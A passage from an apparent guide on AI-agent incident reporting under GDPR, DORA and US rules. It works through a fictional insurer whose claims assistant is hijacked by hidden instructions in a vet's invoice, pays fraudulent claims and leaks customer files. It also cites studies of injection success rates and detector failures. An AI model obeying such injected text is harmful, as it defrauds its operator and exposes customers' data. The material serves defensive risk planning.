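| US Regulation S-P | A covered financial firm notifies its customers | As soon as practicable, and within 30 days | The firm becomes aware of unauthorised access to sensitive customer information |

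The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on technology risk in banks, insurers and other financial firms. The figures for Regulation S-P, a US securities rule on customer privacy, come from *Control 3.4: Incident Reporting and Root Cause Analysis*, a guide for financial firms.

Under the GDPR, the 72-hour notification period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB's guidance treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In the repairs agent's case, a clerk who opens the sent message at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday can see the tenants' names and door codes in it, so the association has until 4:10 p.m. on Friday. It gets no extra time to work out whether an attacker or the agent caused the breach. It can send what it knows and supply the rest in stages, but if it misses the deadline, it must give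 reasons for the delay.

DORA's first reporting deadline depends on when a firm classifies an incident as major. The firm has to notify its regulator within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of learning of the incident. If a bank learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m., it has until 7 p.m. If it classifies the incident at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, it has only one hour. When a firm discovers only after the 24 hours that an incident is major, it gets four hours from the classification. A bank that uses an AI agent should therefore decide beforehand who can classify an incident at night.

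An incident can fall under either law without an attacker. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure, and DORA covers unplanned events that compromise a firm's systems and harm its data or services. An agent's own mistake can therefore start the reporting periods under both laws, even though the team investigating it may consider it a malfunction.

Late notice from an AI company can delay all of this, because the victim's deadline starts only when it becomes aware of the breach. If agents had taken European patients' records in a breach like the Medicare one, and the health agency had first heard of it on day 84, its 72 hours would have begun then. The GDPR requires processors to warn their customers promptly, but an AI company whose agent breaks into an unrelated organisation's systems isn't that organisation's processor. The patients could have waited nearly three months for a warning without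 the agency missing its deadline.

The US has no equally broad rule in force for private companies. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. But CISA's final rule was still pending in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). Federal civilian agencies already have binding deadlines, and CISA encourages everyone else to report voluntarily.

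According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), CISA estimates that its online form takes 30 minutes to complete, including gathering the information. On the revised form, organisations report whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, in terms that let analysts compare reports from different organisations. Such comparisons could help a good deal when one company's agents have attacked several organisations, each of which has seen only its own part of the attack.

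## A worked example of an insurer's claims assistant

This example shows how the register, the controls and the response paths fit together at a fictional pet insurer in the EU. The insurer's assistant reads 2,000 emails a day, retrieves customers' files, drafts replies for claims handlers to send, and pays claims of up to €500 without anyone's approval. It can also open links to invoices that vets keep online. Another company hosts the model. All figures, including costs and attack rates, are invented unless a source is named.

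Real insurers already automate similar work. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a group of agents that the company uses for small food-spoilage claims in Australia. There, an agent summarises the case and a person then makes the payment decision, whereas the invented insurer has no person in that role.

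### The completed register

The assistant has all five roles, each at a different interface. A real register would list a named person wherever this one gives a job title.

| Interface | Role | Main harm | Control | Evidence | Owner | First response step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims mailbox and linked invoices | Target | Hidden text hijacks the assistant | Filter for suspicious text | Results of varied test attacks | Head of security | Send new email to staff |
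| Customer-file search | Data processor | An outsider obtains customers' files | Search only the sender's file | Test searches from a dummy account | Head of customer records | Close the search |
| Draft replies | Tool | A handler sends a wrong refusal | Handler checks the policy first | Planted wrong drafts | Claims team manager | Stop sending and look for similar letters |
| Payment system | Actor | The assistant pays false or mistaken claims | One payment per email | Log of refused second payments | Head of claims payments | Suspend the payment credential |
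| Hosted model | Supply-chain component | A new version misreads invoices | Test every new version on old claims | Dated test results | Supplier contract manager | Return to the approved version, or process claims by hand |

The insurer would like all of these controls but can't install them all at once, so it needs to know which will reduce its losses most.

### A filter or a payment limit

The assistant reads 730,000 emails a year. If 1 in 10,000 is malicious, 73 attacks arrive, and if 5% of those succeed, the insurer should expect 3.65 successful attacks. Vets often send claims in batches, so the software allows up to 50 payments per email. Each success can therefore cost 50 × €500, or €25,000, and the expected loss is

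73 × 5% × €25,000 = €91,250 a year

A team that had recorded only the target role would probably buy a filter, which would cut the expected loss to €45,625 if it halved the success rate. A team that had also recorded the actor role would ask why one email can trigger 50 payments. With a limit of one payment per email, the same 3.65 attacks would succeed but cost €500 each, so the expected loss would be €1,825. Adding the filter would save only another €912.50.

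The 5% success rate is plausible but probably high. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 4.82% of attempts against tool-using agents succeeded, and they call their rates an upper bound.

The rate of malicious emails is closer to a guess. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, the insurer would receive about six malicious emails a year and expect to lose about €7,400. But web pages are a poor guide to claims emails. People send insurers false invoices to get money, whereas website operators had planted about 80% of the injections themselves, and the most common kind only told the AI to return random numbers.

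The limit reduces the loss more than the filter does, whatever the two rates are, because it leaves one-fiftieth of the loss and the filter leaves half. If an email could trigger only two payments, the two controls would be equally effective, and if it could trigger only one, the limit would achieve nothing. With 50 payments, the filter would have to stop 98% of otherwise successful attacks to match the limit.

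A filter may appear to work in one test and fail in another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 detectors, each adjusted to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless text. One detector caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark that resembled its training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The best detector for agents caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 100% in a customer-service benchmark. The attacks were fixed, so attackers who adapt to the detector would probably do better.

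### The cost to legitimate work

Both controls also delay honest customers. One of Liu's detectors wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails at its standard setting. At that rate the insurer would have to check 24 harmless emails a day, which would cost €29,200 a year at five minutes each and €40 an hour. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 5.7% for a defence with several layers.

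The payment limit delays payments to vets who send genuine batches. If 1% of emails contain a batch, and a member of staff spends five minutes on each to release the remaining payments, the limit costs about €24,300 a year.

| Option | Expected fraud | Cost to legitimate work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | €91,250 | €0 | €91,250 |
| Filter, 1.2% false alarms | €45,625 | €29,200 | €74,825 |
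| Filter, 5.7% false alarms | €45,625 | €138,700 | €184,325 |
| Limit, 1% of emails are batches | €1,825 | €24,333 | €26,158 |
| Limit, 3% of emails are batches | €1,825 | €73,000 | €74,825 |
| Limit, 5% of emails are batches | €1,825 | €121,667 | €123,492 |

When batches make up more than 3% of emails, the cheaper filter costs less overall than the limit, so the order of the two controls reverses. The filter costs more than it saves once its false-alarm rate passes about 1.9%. If attacks were as rare as injections on the web, neither control would save as much as it costs.

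*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. An insurer that deals mainly with pet owners could use the simple limit. One that deals mainly with vets could allow batch payments only to bank accounts it has already verified, which would avoid most of the delay.

False alarms can also stop the assistant from finishing its work. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an older AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. The detector that flagged 1.2% of emails in Liu's tests also flagged 30.1% of the harmless records that AgentDojo's tools return. An insurer that used it to screen customer files as well as emails could therefore expect many more interruptions.

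Copying Allianz's Australian arrangement would cost more than the filter or the limit. If the assistant pays 300 claims a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one, the checks cost €146,000 a year. They would also catch ordinary errors, which may be expensive. If the assistant overpays 0.5% of claims by an average of €100, the insurer loses €54,750 a year without any attack. That is 30 times what the insurer would still lose to fraud with the payment limit in place, so comparing payments with invoices should be the next priority after the limit.

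Attackers may also respond to the limit by sending more emails. Five malicious emails a day, 25 times the original number, would bring the loss back to €45,625. A fraudster whose email works once has good reason to send it again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the more robust models, at least half worked a second time. So the assistant, like the repairs agent, also needs a limit on the daily total, in this case the total paid into each bank account. *RATION* (2026) proposes a more general form of this control, which limits the measured risk an agent accumulates during a task.

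### One customer's file or 10,000

A payment limit doesn't protect customers' files. Suppose the assistant can search the files of all 10,000 customers with open claims, and an attacker who hijacks a session can make it leak every file by opening web addresses that contain the data. The 3.65 successful attacks a year would expose 36,500 files, counting a file again each time it leaks. If each exposure costs the insurer €20 in letters, phone calls and compensation, the expected annual loss is €730,000. Restricting the assistant to the sender's file would reduce that to €73.

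| Control | Expected loss from payments | Expected loss from files |
|---|---|---|
| None | €91,250 | €730,000 |
| Filter | €45,625 | €365,000 |
| One payment per email | €1,825 | €730,000 |
| Only the sender's file | €91,250 | €73 |
| One payment per email and only the sender's file | €1,825 | €73 |

For the data processor role, the filter is much better than the payment limit, and restricting the search is better still. The restriction should also come before the payment limit, because it prevents a larger loss. But if a typical hijacking exposed fewer than 1,250 files, the payment limit should come first, because at €20 a file the loss would be less than the €25,000 lost through 50 payments of €500.

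A fraudster who forges a customer's address could still obtain that customer's file, but would need a separate forgery for each customer.

### From a strange payment to a notice

Suppose an attack succeeds before the insurer has installed any of these controls.

| Tuesday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:12 | The assistant reads an invoice that contains hidden instructions. It opens 50 customers' files and pays €500 on each claim, all to one bank account. |
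| 10:05 | A finance clerk notices that one account has received money for 50 customers' pets, and calls the head of claims payments. |
| 10:12 | The head of claims payments suspends the assistant's payment credential. Finance asks the bank to recall the money. |
| 10:20 | Security revokes the assistant's other credentials, checks that the systems refuse them, and sends new email to staff. |
| 10:45 | Security copies the email, invoice, prompts, tool calls, model version, and payment, file and web logs to storage that the assistant can't reach. |
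| 11:30 | The logs show which files the session opened for the fraudster. The data protection officer confirms a personal data breach, so the notice to the authority is due by 11:30 on Friday. |
| 13:00 | Security finds the same hidden text in two unread emails, and asks the model's supplier whether the model has changed. |
| 14:00 | The incident manager decides whether the event is a major incident under DORA. If it is, the first notice is due by 18:00. |
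| 16:30 | The bank has recovered 30 payments, which leaves a loss of €10,000. Finance reports the theft to the police. |

The head of claims payments acts before anyone knows the cause, because each further malicious email could cost €25,000. The next day the assistant can go back to drafting replies, with access to one file at a time. Before it makes payments again, security should give a test copy of the assistant the same invoice and check that the payment system refuses a second payment.

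The investigators should also search older logs for the fraudster's bank account, in case it received a single test payment a few months earlier. Security Magazine reports joint government guidance to keep critical logs for at least a year, which would be long enough to trace such a test.

A team that had labelled the assistant only a "tool" would have prepared for a handler sending a wrong letter. The label is correct for the draft replies, but the team's response plan would start by finding the handler who approved the draft, and nobody had approved these payments. The team might suspect the finance clerk or a dishonest handler and change that person's password, but the assistant's payment credential would still work. If the assistant then read the two remaining emails, the insurer could lose another €50,000.

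The same team would probably have kept prompts and drafts as evidence, but might not have kept a log of the files the assistant opened. Without that log, the team could treat the event as a theft of money and never call the data protection officer. The 50 customers would then not learn that a fraudster might have their details.

### How published methods count controls

The calculations for the filter and the payment limit follow an established approach. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) calls the result an annual loss expectancy, which is the cost of one loss multiplied by the number expected in a year. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) models controls as reductions in the frequency or size of losses. The filter reduces their frequency, and the payment limit reduces their size.

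Huwyler sorts AI threats into nine domains and links them to types of business loss, so that security and finance staff can discuss the same scenario. He tested the taxonomy on 133 public incidents and found a category for every one. This shows that the categories are broad enough, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict losses with them, and the paper has no worked loss figures. The taxonomy also classifies incidents by threat, so prompt injection comes under "Misuse" whether the assistant can only draft letters or can also pay claims. An analyst still needs to find out what the assistant can do before estimating a loss.

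Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method from cybersecurity, divides the calculation further. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) separates how often threats occur from how susceptible the organisation is to them, and primary losses from secondary ones. Here, the 73 emails are the threat frequency, the 5% success rate is the susceptibility, and the €25,000 is the primary loss. The €91,250 excludes secondary losses, such as fines or customers who leave.

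FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* adds that a control is only as useful as it is reliable. In its example, a firewall stops every attack when it works but fails twice a year for 45 days each time. The method calculates the share of time the control works as

(1 − failures per year ÷ 365)^(days each failure lasts)

which gives about 78%. The firewall therefore cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 10% to about 2%, a reduction worth about $800,000.

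The same unreliability would greatly weaken the insurer's payment limit. If software updates switched it off twice a year and nobody noticed for 45 days each time, the expected loss would be more than €21,000 instead of €1,825. With a weekly check, each failure would last three and a half days on average, and the expected loss would be about €3,500. The limit would still leave less fraud than the filter unless it was off for nearly half the year.

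These methods can also make a control's effect look easier to measure than it is. *Belief at Risk* (2026) proposes estimating the effect by comparing the number of incidents before and after an organisation introduces the control. But the insurer expects only 3.65 successful attacks a year, and it would see two or fewer in about 29% of years even if the filter did nothing. A fall from four incidents to two would therefore be weak evidence that the filter works, and the insurer would find out sooner by running test attacks.

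Multiplication also assumes that each part of the calculation stays the same when another changes. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), for example, risk rises linearly with the frequency of failures. A senior risk manager quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* objects that the relationship between controls and losses isn't that simple, because controls are only as good as the weakest link. The insurer could spend heavily on its filter and still lose €25,000 at a time through an invoice link that the filter doesn't inspect.

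### What expected loss hides

The expected loss of €91,250 is an average, and the insurer's actual losses would vary from year to year. If attacks succeed independently, about one year in 40 would have no successful attacks, while one in 14 would have at least seven, costing €175,000 or more. Huwyler suggests setting reserves at a level such as the 95% value at risk, the amount that losses should not exceed in 95% of years. The insurer's 95% value at risk is €175,000, nearly twice its expected loss.

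Clustered successes would make the worst years much worse. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no malicious email works, but in the tenth year attackers find one that works half the time. The average is still 3.65 successes a year, but the bad year has about 36 and costs roughly €900,000. With one payment per email, it would cost about €18,000. An insurer that compared only the averages would overlook how much the one-payment limit protects it in a bad year.

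*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty by giving each quantity a range. Software then draws values from the ranges many times (Monte Carlo simulation) to produce estimates such as "a 10% chance of losing more than €200,000 in a year". This is more informative than a single average, but the ranges are based largely on experts' estimates because there is so little data on harm from AI.

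Insurers that want to cover AI agents face the same shortage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of other cyber and software losses to judge how large a loss could be, but doesn't treat them as direct evidence of how often agents cause claims. Its loss figures are therefore stress tests. The €91,250 is also best read as a stress test, showing the cost if the assumptions hold.

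The calculation also includes only the insurer's own costs. At €20 a file, a customer who receives some unwanted emails counts the same as one whom the leak puts in physical danger. Most of the second customer's loss would never appear in the insurer's accounts.
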